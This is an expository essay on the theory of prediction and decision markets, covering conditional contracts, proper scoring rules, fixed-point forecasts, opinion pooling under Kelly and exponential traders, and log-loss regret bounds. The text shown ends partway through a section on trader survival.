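# How prediction markets and decision markets combine beliefs and choices, and what can be proved about them

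## Contracts, prices, scoring rules and fixed points

In a prediction market, people trade claims on an uncertain event, and the organisers are interested mainly in the price, which they read as a probability. A decision market has a separate price for the likely result of each available action, and somebody uses those prices to choose an action. Economists, computer scientists and decision theorists have proved many results about both, mostly using the same few tools: a contract that pays 1 or 0, a payment that rewards honest forecasts, a running total of forecasting error, and a forecast that stays correct after people have reacted to it.

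The idea goes back to a general argument about prices in Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is always scattered among people who each know something about their own circumstances. If a source of tin disappears, for example, the price rises and users economise without needing to know why. The change then spreads to substitutes for tin and to substitutes for those substitutes. Hayek was writing about the use of resources, not forecasting, and he thought the adjustments were probably never perfect.

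The Iowa Electronic Markets made forecasting the purpose. *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) describes these markets, which have run since 1988 on elections, film receipts and company earnings, among other things. The economist Robin Hanson supplied much of the design theory that followed. His *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) cites a count in which the Iowa prices beat major opinion polls of the same date in 451 of 596 comparisons on US presidential elections, or about three in four. The count is encouraging, but it dates from 2001, so it covers at most four presidential elections, and the comparisons are far from independent.

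### A contract that pays 1 or 0

The basic contract pays 1 if a stated event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose a firm's board is considering whether to replace its chief executive, and the event is that the firm meets its profit target next year. A trader who gives this a probability of 0.7 can buy the contract at 0.6. By her estimate, she gains 0.4 with probability 0.7 and loses 0.6 with probability 0.3, so her expected profit is 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10. In general, a buyer with belief p who pays c expects to make p − c, so a trader who cares only about expected profit buys when the price is below her belief and sells when it is above. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down.

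A price of 0.6 can be read as a 60% forecast. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, report that the literature has raised caveats about this reading but does not treat them as critical in typical applications. The caveats matter more for proofs. Strictly, a price of 0.6 shows only that nobody with money to spare wants to push it further. Whose belief the price reflects depends on how much each trader is willing to stake.

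A trade also needs someone on the other side. Hanson points out that rational people who have already hedged their risks should not want to bet against each other, since what some gain others must lose. A sponsor can get around this by funding a market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. The sponsor should expect to lose some money in exchange for the information.

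### Conditional contracts and decision markets

For the board, whether the firm will meet its target matters less than whether a new chief executive would make that more likely. Under a conditional contract, the trade stands if the board replaces the chief executive. If the board keeps her, the market cancels the trade and refunds both sides.

If q is the probability that the board replaces her, p is the trader's probability that the firm then meets its target, and c is the price, the expected profit from buying is q × (p − c), since a cancelled trade yields no profit or loss. As long as q is above zero, its size doesn't affect whether to buy or sell. With p = 0.7, c = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the trader expects a profit of 0.02, compared with 0.10 from the ordinary contract. The incentive is weaker but still favors the same trade, so one can read the price as a conditional probability.

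Hanson's *Policy Markets*, a short 1996 web page, describes a way to estimate a conditional probability without refunds. One asset pays 1 if the board replaces the chief executive and the firm meets its target. Another pays 1 if the board replaces her, whether or not the firm meets its target. People trade one asset for the other, and the exchange rate estimates P(both) / P(replacement), which is by definition the probability that the firm meets its target given that the board replaces her.

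The Iowa markets used a variant of this in 1996. Berg and Rietz describe a contract that paid the Republican share of the two-party vote if Robert Dole became the Republican nominee, and a second contract that paid the Democratic share. Both became worthless if the party chose someone else. Together they paid 1 if Dole won the nomination, so the sum of their prices forecast his chance of winning it. Dividing each price by that sum gives the forecast of that party's vote share if Dole were nominated. For example, hypothetical prices of 0.36 for the Republican contract and 0.44 for the Democratic one would forecast an 80% chance that Dole is nominated and a 45% share of the vote for him if he is.

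A decision market consists of one conditional market for each action and a rule that picks an action from the prices. One example from Wang and Pfeiffer is the MAX rule, which always picks the action with the highest predicted probability of the desired outcome. If the price of "meets target" is 0.62 in the market conditional on replacement and 0.55 in the market conditional on keeping, the board chooses replacement. The "keep" market then refunds its traders, and its forecast of 0.55 cannot be checked against an outcome.

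*Markets for Telling CEOs to Step Down* (Hanson, 1996) proposes a second market in a company's shares, with trades called off unless the chief executive steps down within the year. Shareholders would compare the price in this market with the ordinary share price, not with the price in a separate "keep" market. Because the ordinary price averages over both possibilities, the gap between the two prices shrinks as replacement becomes more likely, though its sign stays the same. If traders think the shares are worth 110 after a replacement and 100 otherwise, and give replacement a probability of 0.2, the ordinary price is 102 and the gap is 8. If they give it a probability of 0.9, the ordinary price is 109 and the gap is 1.

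Hanson still favoured the example years later. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014*, notes published by a charity evaluator, he guesses that starting such markets for the Fortune 500 would cost about $1 million. The example is attractive because the decision is clearly defined and its consequences are visible fairly soon. According to FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later*, a post by a forecasting company, nobody ever built such a market. Hanson has meanwhile extended the idea to whole governments under the name futarchy.

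### Paying for honest forecasts

We can also get a probability by asking a forecaster for it. The difficulty is designing a payment that she expects to be highest when she states what she believes.

A scoring rule specifies in advance what a forecaster will be paid for each report and outcome. Write s_i(r) for the score of a report r when outcome i happens. A forecaster with beliefs p expects a score equal to the sum of p_i × s_i(r) over all outcomes. The rule is proper if reporting r = p maximizes this sum for every p, and strictly proper if every other report gives a smaller sum. The two standard examples are the logarithmic rule, s_i(r) = log r_i, and the quadratic rule, s_i(r) = 2r_i − Σ r_k², also called the Brier score. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Brier with being the first, in 1950, to look for a score that forecasters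 could not exploit by reporting dishonestly.

Much of the literature reverses the sign of scores and treats them as penalties, so lower is better. For a yes-or-no event, the quadratic penalty is (r − y)², where r is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The logarithmic penalty, called log loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

The table shows the penalty that a forecaster who believes the event has probability 0.7 expects for various reports. Logarithms are natural. The right-hand column uses a tempting but improper rule, the absolute difference between the report and the outcome.

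| Report | Expected log loss | Expected quadratic penalty | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.632 | 0.220 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.210 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.639 | 0.220 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.250 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.300 | 0.30 |

Under both proper rules, the expected penalty is lowest at a report of 0.7. Under plain distance, it is lowest when the forecaster claims certainty. For the quadratic rule, the expected penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². Only the second term depends on the report r, so the penalty is lowest at r = p. For log loss, setting the derivative p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) to zero also gives r = p. Both calculations hold p fixed while r varies, so they assume that the report cannot affect the outcome.

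A scoring rule used alone gives a sponsor a separate forecast from each forecaster. Hanson turned scoring rules into a market by letting people take turns revising a single forecast. Anyone may replace the current forecast, and receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. Suppose the current forecast is 0.6 and our trader, who believes the probability is 0.7, moves it to 0.7 under the logarithmic rule. She gains 0.154 if the event happens and loses 0.288 if it does not. Given her belief, her expected gain is 0.022, the difference between the log losses for 0.6 and 0.7 in the table. She cannot change the old forecast's score, so if she trades only once, she still does best by reporting her true belief. With the logarithmic rule, this mechanism is called the logarithmic market maker.

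### Log loss over time, and regret

Adding up the log losses on a series of forecasts is the same as multiplying the probabilities given to the actual outcomes and taking minus the logarithm of the product. The total therefore measures how low a probability the forecasts gave to the whole series of outcomes.

A forecaster's total loss means little on its own, so theorists measure regret, which is that loss minus the total loss of the best participant or expert in hindsight. Suppose three events all happen. One expert gave each a probability of 0.8, another gave each 0.5, and the market price was 0.65 every time. The better expert's total log loss is 0.67 and the market's is 1.29, so the market's regret is 0.62. Theorists look for an upper bound on regret that holds for every possible sequence of outcomes and grows more slowly than the number of events, because the bound per event then shrinks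 towards zero. Low regret doesn't guarantee good forecasts, since even the best expert may have forecast badly.

### Forecasts that come true because of themselves

A published forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. Suppose someone publishes a probability r that the chief executive will leave this year, and a high r weakens her position, so that the actual probability becomes f(r) = 0.2 + 0.5r. Publishing 0.8 makes the actual probability 0.6, and publishing 0.2 makes it 0.3. Only a forecast of 0.4 matches the probability that results from publishing it. A forecast p that satisfies p = f(p) is called a fixed point.

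Proper scoring rules no longer ensure that an accurate report scores best here. Under the quadratic rule, the self-consistent report of 0.4 has an average penalty of 0.24, while a report of 0 has an average penalty of 0.20. The report of 0 is wrong, since she still leaves with probability 0.2, but it makes her departure less likely and the outcome easier to predict.

By the one-dimensional form of Brouwer's theorem, every continuous function f from the interval [0, 1] into itself has at least one fixed point. The graph of f starts on or above the diagonal of the unit square, the line where output equals input, because f(0) is at least 0. It ends on or below the diagonal because f(1) is at most 1. Since the graph has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, which follows formally from applying the intermediate value theorem to f(p) − p. The general theorem also covers forecasts over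 several outcomes.

A curve with a break may never meet the diagonal. For example, the forecast might be the probability that the firm misses its target, and the board might replace the chief executive if the forecast is 0.5 or more and keep her otherwise. The risk of missing the target is 0.3 if she is replaced and 0.8 if she stays. No published forecast is then correct, because any forecast of 0.5 or more is higher than the resulting risk and any forecast below 0.5 is lower than it.

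The board can ensure that a fixed point exists by randomizing its decision. If its chance of replacing her rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 0.4 to 1 at a forecast of 0.6, then f is continuous and has a fixed point at about 0.514. Brouwer's theorem guarantees only that a fixed point exists. Other continuous functions have several, and even a single fixed point may be hard to reach. In this example, a forecaster who starts at 0.5 and repeatedly updates the forecast to the risk it produced will announce 0.55, then 0.425, then about 0.74, and will eventually alternate between 0.3 and 0.8 indefinitely.

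### Five guarantees

Theorems about markets prove narrower properties than the "accuracy" or "efficiency" that people often praise markets for. Proving one of these narrower properties seldom proves another.

A theorem may show that the price equals a known average of the traders' beliefs. For example, if two equally influential traders give an event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the price might be 0.7. Such a theorem describes how the market combines beliefs, and it holds even if all of them are unreasonable.

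A theorem may show that the market learns, meaning that its regret stays small over a long series of events. Such a result connects prices with outcomes, but it doesn't guarantee that any single forecast is accurate. This makes it less useful for rare decisions, such as whether a board should replace its chief executive.

Another claim is that the price reveals pooled private information, meaning that it settles where it would if everyone shared their evidence. Pooling evidence is quite different from averaging beliefs. Suppose two directors both start from 0.5, and each privately sees evidence that moves her to 0.7. Any average of their beliefs is 0.7. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, combining them multiplies the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, and the right probability is about 0.84. If both directors had read the same memo, it would still be 0.7. Hanson points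 out that somebody's probability alone isn't enough to work out what she knows, because different bodies of information can lead to the same number.

A fourth guarantee is that nobody can exploit the prices. In the simplest version, no combination of trades yields a sure profit. This fails if "meets target" sells at 0.6 and "misses target" at 0.5, because anyone can sell one of each for 1.1, pay out exactly 1, and keep the difference. In stronger versions, no strategy in a given class can exploit the prices over an unlimited run of trades. Prices can meet the stronger versions and still be inaccurate if no trader in the class knows enough to profit from the errors.

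A board wants a guarantee that the market will lead it to the best action. For that, the conditional prices of 0.62 and 0.55 must reflect the effects of replacing and keeping the chief executive, and traders must have an incentive to report honestly even though the prices determine which contracts count. Wang and Pfeiffer note that under deterministic decision rules such as MAX, traders do not always have this incentive, whatever scoring rule the market uses.

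## Which average of beliefs the price represents

Suppose three traders disagree about whether a firm will meet its profit target, and nothing they see in the market changes their minds. Their bets still lead to a single price. Economists find it by solving for a competitive equilibrium, a price at which every trader holds the position she likes best and purchases equal sales. They usually assume that each trader ignores her own small effect on the price. The resulting price is a kind of average of the traders' beliefs, and which kind depends on how much each trader bets when the price differs from what she believes.

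### Kelly bettors and the wealth-weighted mean

A trader who stakes everything on every favourable bet maximises her expected profit, but over a long run of bets she is almost certain to go broke. A Kelly bettor instead stakes the fraction of her wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth. Over a long enough run, she will with probability 1 end up richer than an otherwise identical trader who bets differently. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) derives the price in a market where everyone is a Kelly bettor.

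Let a trader have wealth w and belief p, and let the price be c. If she buys x contracts, she will have w + (1 − c)x if the event happens and w − cx if it does not. She chooses x to maximise

p ln(w + (1 − c)x) + (1 − p) ln(w − cx).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p(1 − c)/(w + (1 − c)x) = (1 − p)c/(w − cx), and solving for x gives

x = w(p − c) / (c(1 − c)).

A negative x is a sale. In equilibrium the positions of all traders add up to zero. They all face the same c(1 − c), so that factor drops out and leaves Σ w_i(p_i − c) = 0. If the w_i are shares of total wealth, which add up to 1, then

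c = Σ w_i p_i.

The price is therefore the mean belief, weighted by wealth. Suppose the three traders hold 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the money and give the event probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The price is 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.59, while the unweighted average of their beliefs is 0.50. At that price the first trader buys about 0.43 contracts, which puts just over half her wealth at risk. The second sells about 0.11 and the third about 0.32, so the market clears.

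Many bettors find the full Kelly stake alarming and bet only a fixed fraction λ of it. Such a trader takes the same position as a full Kelly bettor with λ times her wealth, so the price becomes Σ λ_i w_i p_i / Σ λ_i w_i. If only the richest of the three traders halves her stakes, the weights become proportional to 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the price falls from 0.59 to 0.52.

Beygelzimer and colleagues interpret λ as confidence. A trader with λ = 0.5 bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief lies halfway between her own and the price. They also give a Bayesian reason for mixing the two. If her belief rests on t independent observations and she thinks the price rests on t′, she should set λ = t/(t + t′). Most people would probably do well to choose a low value. In an online forecasting contest that the paper cites, the plain average of all entries beat 99.7% of the participants. But each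 trader chooses her own λ, so a trader who overrates herself gets as much extra weight in the price as one who knows more.

### Manski's objection

The wealth-weighted mean depends on a Kelly bettor's position growing in proportion to the gap between her belief and the price. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski 2004) considers traders who care only about expected profit and have fixed budgets unrelated to their beliefs. Such a trader bets her whole budget whenever the price differs from her belief. At a price of 0.70, a trader who believes the probability is 0.71 buys as many contracts as one with the same budget who believes it is 0.99.

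At a price of c, a budget of 1 buys 1/c contracts on the event or 1/(1 − c) contracts against it. If a share s of the traders give the event a probability above c, the two sides balance when s/c = (1 − s)/(1 − c), so s = c. A price of 0.70 therefore means that 70% of the traders give the event a probability above 0.70.

At a price of 0.70, the mean belief can be anywhere between 0.49 and 0.91. It approaches 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if 70% of the traders put the probability barely above 0.70 and the rest put it near 0. It approaches 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 = 0.91 if 30% put the probability barely below 0.70 and the rest are almost certain of the event. In general, if the price is c, the mean lies between c² and 2c − c². The price is the midpoint of this interval, whose width is 2c(1 − c), so a price of 0.5 is compatible with any mean between 0.25 and 0.75. In October 2002, a contract on Saddam Hussein's removal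 from power by the following June traded at 0.75. On Manski's assumptions, the traders' mean belief was between 0.56 and 0.94.

Letting traders revise their beliefs part of the way towards the price does not change the result, because a trader who stays on the same side of the price still bets her whole budget. *Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi 2023) proves a version of the result for any finite number of traders with equal endowments. If budgets differ, one can count the money on each side of the price instead of the number of traders. The three traders above would then arrive at 0.50, not 0.59, because half the money belongs to the trader who believes 0.8 and the other half to traders who believe 0.5 or less.

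When traders bet their whole budgets, the price can also be almost unaffected by one trader's belief. Suppose two such traders have equal budgets and assign the event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. The price is 0.6, and it stays there even if the second trader becomes certain of the event, since she has no more money to bet. Eisenberg and Gale noticed this in their 1959 analysis of racetrack betting and called such results pathological. In *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, Pennock and Wellman (2013) attribute them to the arbitrary budgets.

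### How far the price usually is from the mean belief

In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) answered Manski with two sets of conditions under which the price equals the mean belief. The first is that traders have logarithmic utility, which amounts to Kelly betting, and that their wealth is unrelated to their beliefs. The second drops logarithmic utility and requires two kinds of symmetry. Each trader's position must depend only on the gap between her belief and the price, with equal and opposite positions for equal and opposite gaps. The distribution of beliefs must also be symmetric around its mean. If the price equals the mean, every buyer then has a matching seller whose belief is as far below the price as the buyer's is above it.

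They also computed how far the price is from the mean belief when these conditions fail. With beliefs spread evenly over a range of ten percentage points, the gap was typically within one percentage point for the risk-averse traders they modelled. It was larger for risk-neutral traders, for more widely spread beliefs and for prices near 0 or 1. Traders bolder than Kelly bettors pulled the price towards 0.5, and more cautious ones pushed it towards 0 or 1.

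Much of the disagreement is about how traders' beliefs are distributed. Even with Manski's risk-neutral traders, the price is fairly near the mean belief if their beliefs are close together. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0.75 and 0.85, the price that equals the share of traders with beliefs above it is 0.773, less than three points below the mean of 0.80. The wide bounds come from crowds in which many traders are nearly certain and the others are bunched near the price. Manski's point is still logically correct, because one cannot tell from the price alone which kind of crowd produced it. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, likewise found that both risk aversion and the distribution of beliefs significantly affect the price.

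The available data favour the milder view but don't settle the matter. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 0.55, while about 62% of people polled thought he was more likely to win. Wolfers and Zitzewitz fitted several distributions of belief to these two numbers, assuming different attitudes to risk, and obtained mean beliefs between 0.54 and 0.59. This test is easy to pass, because prices near 0.5 tend to be close to the mean belief anyway.

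Wolfers and Zitzewitz's larger dataset came from a football contest in which about 1,320 players per game stated probabilities and earned points under a quadratic scoring rule. Market prices for the same games were close to the players' mean or median belief. Where they differed, the prices were further from 0.5, as one would expect from cautious traders. The best fit was a relative risk aversion of about 5, on a scale where a risk-neutral trader has 0 and a Kelly bettor has 1. A comparison of stock options with a consumer survey gave 1 or 2. Wolfers and Zitzewitz call these estimates only suggestive, and in both cases the people who stated their beliefs were not necessarily those who set the prices.

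### How attitudes to risk select the formula

A more general calculation explains why caution matters so much. Economists describe a trader's attitude to risk by a utility function u, which assigns a value to each level of wealth. Its slope u′ is the value of a little extra money. At the trader's best position,

c/(1 − c) = p/(1 − p) × u′(wealth if the event happens) / u′(wealth if it does not).

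A trader whose probability for an event is higher than the contract's price buys contracts that pay her if the event happens. As she buys more, extra money becomes worth less to her in that outcome, and she stops when this exactly offsets her optimism. Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Compact Securities Markets for Pareto Optimal Reallocation of Risk*, call her belief, adjusted for the value she puts on extra money in each outcome, her risk-neutral probability. In equilibrium, all traders have the same risk-neutral probability for each contract on offer, and it equals the contract's price. An observer who sees only a trader's bets cannot separate her belief from the value she puts on money in each outcome.

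Putting logarithmic utility into this condition gives the Kelly formula again. The other convenient case is exponential utility, u(y) = −e^(−y/t), where t is the trader's risk tolerance. If she holds x contracts, the ratio of the two slopes is e^(−x/t), so her position is

x = t × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(c/(1 − c))].

Again the positions must add up to zero, so the logarithm of the price's odds is an average of the logarithms of the traders' odds. Each trader is weighted by her share of the total risk tolerance, regardless of her wealth. The same price results from taking the weighted geometric mean of the traders' probabilities for the event, doing the same for its complement, and rescaling the two results to add up to 1. Pennock and Wellman derived this formula and showed that the whole group trades like one person whose probability for the event is the equilibrium price and whose risk tolerance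 is the sum of everyone's.

Statisticians already knew both formulas as opinion pools, which are rules for combining several people's probabilities into one. They call the arithmetic version the linear pool and the geometric version the logarithmic pool. Critics had long complained that the weights in such pools were arbitrary, since nobody could say what it means for one expert to be twice as good as another. In a market, the weights represent traders' wealth under logarithmic utility and their risk tolerance under exponential utility. Neither measures expertise, although wealth may come to reflect it if better forecasters win money over time.

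For moderate beliefs, the two pools give similar answers. If the three traders' shares of risk tolerance are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the geometric pool gives 0.60 and the arithmetic pool gives 0.59. The pools differ much more when a trader is nearly certain. With equal weights on beliefs of 0.5 and 0.99, the arithmetic pool gives 0.745 and the geometric pool gives 0.91. A trader with exponential utility who is completely certain will bet without limit at any price short of certainty.

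### When traders agree

If all traders hold the same beliefs about everything, both pools return those beliefs. But if they agree about one event and disagree about others, the geometric pool can give that event a different probability from the one they agree on. Suppose a firm may report a profit, a small loss or a large loss. Two equally weighted traders both think a profit has probability 0.5. One gives a small loss 0.4 and a large loss 0.1, and the other does the reverse. The geometric means are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 0.9, so rescaling them to add up to 1 raises the probability of a profit to 0.56.

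With exponential traders, a market that offers only a contract on "profit" has a price of 0.50. Adding separate contracts for the two kinds of loss raises that price to 0.56, even though no trader's beliefs have changed. The arithmetic pool gives 0.50 in both cases. Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that this protects the arithmetic pool against anyone who tries to influence a probability by adding events to the agenda or removing them.

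Dietrich and List argue that a pool should return a unanimous belief if everyone has the same information, but not if each person has private evidence. In the second case, they recommend multiplying the probabilities and rescaling. For the earlier example of two directors who each reached 0.7 on independent evidence, this gives the right answer, 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84. A market of traders with fixed beliefs never combines beliefs this way under either utility function. It can reach 0.84 only if traders infer one another's evidence from the price.

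### New evidence and underreaction

Suppose all traders receive the same evidence and agree on how strongly it supports the event. A pool is externally Bayesian if updating the traders' beliefs and then pooling them gives the same probability as pooling them first and then updating the result.

With the geometric pool, updating each trader's probabilities on the evidence and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and then updating. Updating multiplies each trader's probability for an outcome by the likelihood of the evidence given that outcome. Since the weights add up to 1, the geometric mean contains that likelihood exactly once, as the updated pool does.

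With fixed weights, the arithmetic pool can give a different result depending on whether updating comes before or after pooling. Suppose one trader gives an event a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, with equal weights, and both see evidence that is nine times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. The arithmetic and geometric pools of their initial beliefs are both 0.5, and updating that on the evidence gives 0.90. If the traders update first, their beliefs become 0.988 and 0.5. The geometric pool of these is also 0.90, but the arithmetic pool is 0.744.

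Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs in Prediction Markets*, proved that market prices often respond too little to evidence. Their traders begin with different beliefs but all learn the available evidence, and each can invest only a limited amount. In their simplest example, the traders are risk-neutral, have equal budgets and start from beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without evidence, the price is 0.5. Evidence that is nine times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't raises the price to 0.75, but it would move an outside observer from 0.5 to 0.90.

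This happens because good news makes the contract more expensive. Optimists can then afford fewer contracts with their limited budgets, while pessimists can afford more contracts against the event. For the market to balance, the price must be low enough that some former pessimists switch to buying the contract. At a price of 0.75, the trader who is indifferent between the two sides began with a belief of 0.25.

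Ottaviani and Sørensen show that prices underreact even without a strict budget if traders become more willing to take risks as they get richer, as Kelly bettors do. Their formula for Kelly bettors with the same initial beliefs gives a price of 0.82 after the nine-to-one evidence. With exponential utility, prices do not underreact as long as nobody reaches a trading limit, which fits the geometric pool's behaviour above. Underreaction also disappears over a wide range of evidence if the organisers cap the number of contracts a trader may buy instead of the money she may spend.

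Ottaviani and Sørensen offer this as an explanation of the favourite-longshot bias, a common finding in betting markets that favourites win more often than their prices imply and outsiders less often. The explanation is consistent with Wolfers and Zitzewitz, because a Kelly market's price can equal the traders' mean belief exactly, both before and after the news, and still move less than a Bayesian observer's probability would.

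### Events that everyone considers independent

Two Kelly bettors with equal wealth both think that events A and B are independent. One gives each event a probability of 0.9, and the other gives each 0.1. Their probabilities that both events happen are therefore 0.81 and 0.01, and the arithmetic mean is 0.41. The mean for each event alone is 0.5, so if the pooled probabilities treated the events as independent, the joint probability would be 0.25. Instead, the pooled probability of B given A is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, even though both bettors consider A irrelevant to B.

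The price of a conditional contract can therefore depend on what else is for sale. If traders can bet on every combination of A and B, a contract on B conditional on A costs 0.82. If that contract is the only one on offer, the same two traders set its price at 0.5, the mean of their probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1. The prices differ because bets on A leave the first trader with most of the money whenever A happens, and she also thinks B is likely. Reading the 0.82 as evidence that A makes B likelier would attribute to the traders a view that neither holds.

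The geometric pool gives all four combinations of A and B a probability of 0.25, so the events stay independent. *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (Pennock and Wellman, 2013) points out that the pool always preserves agreed independence when there are only two events, but can fail to when there is a third. Suppose two traders agree that A and B are independent and each has probability 0.5. They also agree that a third event, C, has probability 0.5 if A and B have the same result. If the results differ, one trader gives C a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Taking geometric means and rescaling them lowers the probability of the combinations on which the traders disagree. The probability that A and B both happen rises from 0.25 to about 0.31, so they are no longer independent.

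### Why no pool has every property

Could a cleverer formula do better? Several theorems from the 1980s rule out most of what one might hope for.

Genest proved in 1984 that no pool can satisfy all of the following conditions:

- It returns unanimous beliefs.
- It is externally Bayesian.
- It gives an event the same probability whether one pools detailed outcomes and adds them up, or pools the event directly.
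- It does not simply copy one person's beliefs in every case.

As the examples above showed, the arithmetic pool violates the second condition and the geometric pool violates the third. For a single yes-or-no event, the geometric pool satisfies all the conditions, because there are no finer outcomes to add up.

Aczél and Wagner, and also McConway, proved a related theorem that, with more than two possible outcomes, only arithmetic pools both preserve unanimous beliefs and make each event's pooled probability depend solely on people's probabilities for that event. The geometric pool has no equally simple justification. Dietrich and List note that other externally Bayesian pools also respect unanimity, with weights that vary with the beliefs, although Pennock and Wellman describe the geometric pool as the only one.

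Independence is even harder to preserve. Genest and Wagner proved in 1987 that, with at least five possible outcomes, no pool preserves every independence people agree on unless it copies one person. Their theorem assumes that the pool's relative probability of two outcomes depends only on what people think about those two. But a pool may not need to preserve them all. Dietrich and List doubt that a group should preserve an accidental independence, and would rather protect those that reflect causal structure. Genest's theorem is more troubling for a market, because it is hard to give up either consistent updating or prices that do not depend on how finely the organisers divide the outcomes.

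All these theorems concern a fixed formula that takes in only people's beliefs. A Kelly market is an exception in one respect, because its weights are shares of wealth, which change when bets settle. In the example where the traders believed 0.9 and 0.1, suppose they could bet in advance on the evidence, which had probability 0.9 if the event was going to happen and 0.1 if it was not. When the evidence appeared, the first trader would win money from the second, and their wealth shares would go from 0.5 each to 0.82 and 0.18. The wealth-weighted mean of their updated beliefs would then be 0.90, the answer that the arithmetic pool with fixed weights missed.

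## How a market learns from outcomes

A trader's influence on the price can change even if her beliefs never do, because every settled bet moves money from one trader to another. The three Kelly bettors in the earlier example hold 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the money, give the firm probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 of meeting its target, and trade at 0.59. When the contract settles at the end of the year, any trader who gave the actual result a higher probability than the market price implied will have more money to stake on next year's contract.

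### Bayes' rule with wealth as the prior

A Kelly bettor with wealth w and belief p holds x = w(p − c)/(c(1 − c)) contracts when the price is c. If the event happens, she ends up with w + (1 − c)x, which simplifies to w × p/c. If it doesn't, she has w − cx, or w × (1 − p)/(1 − c). In both cases, settlement multiplies her wealth by the ratio of her probability for the actual outcome to the market's probability for it.

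If the firm meets its target, the first trader's share of the money rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.8/0.59 = 0.678. The second trader's falls to 0.254 and the third's to 0.068. If each trader gives next year's target the same probability as this year's, the new price is 0.683. If the firm had missed, the shares would have become 0.244, 0.366 and 0.390, and the new price would have been 0.456.

Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is Bayes' rule. Imagine an observer who is sure that one of the three traders has the right probability but doesn't know which. She starts with a probability of w_i that it is trader i. After the event happens, she multiplies each w_i by p_i and divides by the sum of these products. That sum is the price c, so her new probabilities, w_i p_i/c, are exactly the new wealth shares. The traders don't need to revise their beliefs. The prior in this calculation is just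 the distribution of money when trading began, and there may be no good reason to believe it.

### A bound for every sequence of outcomes

Now let the same traders bet on T events in a row, with beliefs that may differ from one event to the next. Write L for the market's total log loss and L_i for trader i's. Her final wealth is her initial share w_i multiplied by one ratio for each event, her probability for what happened divided by the market's. The product of her probabilities is e^(−L_i) and the product of the market's is e^(−L), so she ends with w_i × e^(L − L_i). Trading only moves money around, so nobody can end up with more than all of it, and this number is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives

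L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i).

The bound holds for every trader, including whoever turns out to be best, and for every sequence of outcomes, even one an adversary chose to make the market predict badly. The extra term does not grow with the number of events. It is 0.69 for a trader who starts with half the money and 4.6 for one of 100 traders who start with equal amounts. Over 150 events, 4.6 comes to about 0.03 per event.

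Since the final shares must add up to 1, the market's loss L satisfies e^(−L) = Σ w_i e^(−L_i) exactly. Suppose the three traders keep the same beliefs through ten events, of which seven happen. Their log losses are 6.39, 6.93 and 11.94, and the market's is 6.78. Its regret is therefore 0.39, below the limit of 0.69. The first trader now owns 74% of the money and the third about 0.1%, and the price is 0.72.

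Fractional Kelly betting weakens the guarantee. A trader who stakes a constant fraction λ of the Kelly amount bets like a full Kelly bettor with belief λp + (1 − λ)c. Because the logarithm is concave, the total log loss of this mixed belief is at most λL_i + (1 − λ)L. Substituting this bound for L_i in the full Kelly guarantee and rearranging gives L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i)/λ. If everyone bets a fifth of the Kelly stake, the regret bound is five times as large.

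Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that a trader could choose her own λ by the same logic. She treats herself and the market as two experts, starts with half her weight on each, and shifts weight according to their records. Following the market means not betting, so she can lose at most half of her wealth.

### Simulated Kelly markets

Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and held fixed beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1. They bet 150 times on an event whose true probability was 0.5. The price closely followed the share of past periods in which the event had happened.

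The event occurred in 10 of the first 15 periods. Each trader's wealth, plotted against her belief, then lay almost exactly on the curve that describes the beliefs of a Bayesian who started out considering every probability equally likely and saw 10 successes in 15 trials. Wealth peaked near a belief of 2/3. The mean of the curve is 11/17, or about 0.65, which is approximately the market price.

In a second run, everyone staked a fifth of the Kelly amount. The price stayed much more volatile, even after the observed frequency had settled near 0.5. It closely matched a discounted frequency in which each period counted 0.96 times as much as the next, so an outcome's influence halved in about 17 periods. The 0.96 was tuned by hand, and the paper gives no theorem for it. Wealth also stayed more evenly spread than it would have under full Kelly betting, where it follows Bayes' rule.

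The first run makes the market look better than the theorem alone would justify, because its 100 beliefs are spread over the whole range, so some trader is nearly right whatever the true probability is. A market with less varied beliefs may have no such trader.

### Who survives, and where the price goes

Suppose the three traders go on betting forever on events that each happen with probability 0.7. None of them believes 0.7. The useful measure of a trader's error here is relative entropy, the extra log loss per event that she should expect from using her belief p instead of the true probability π:

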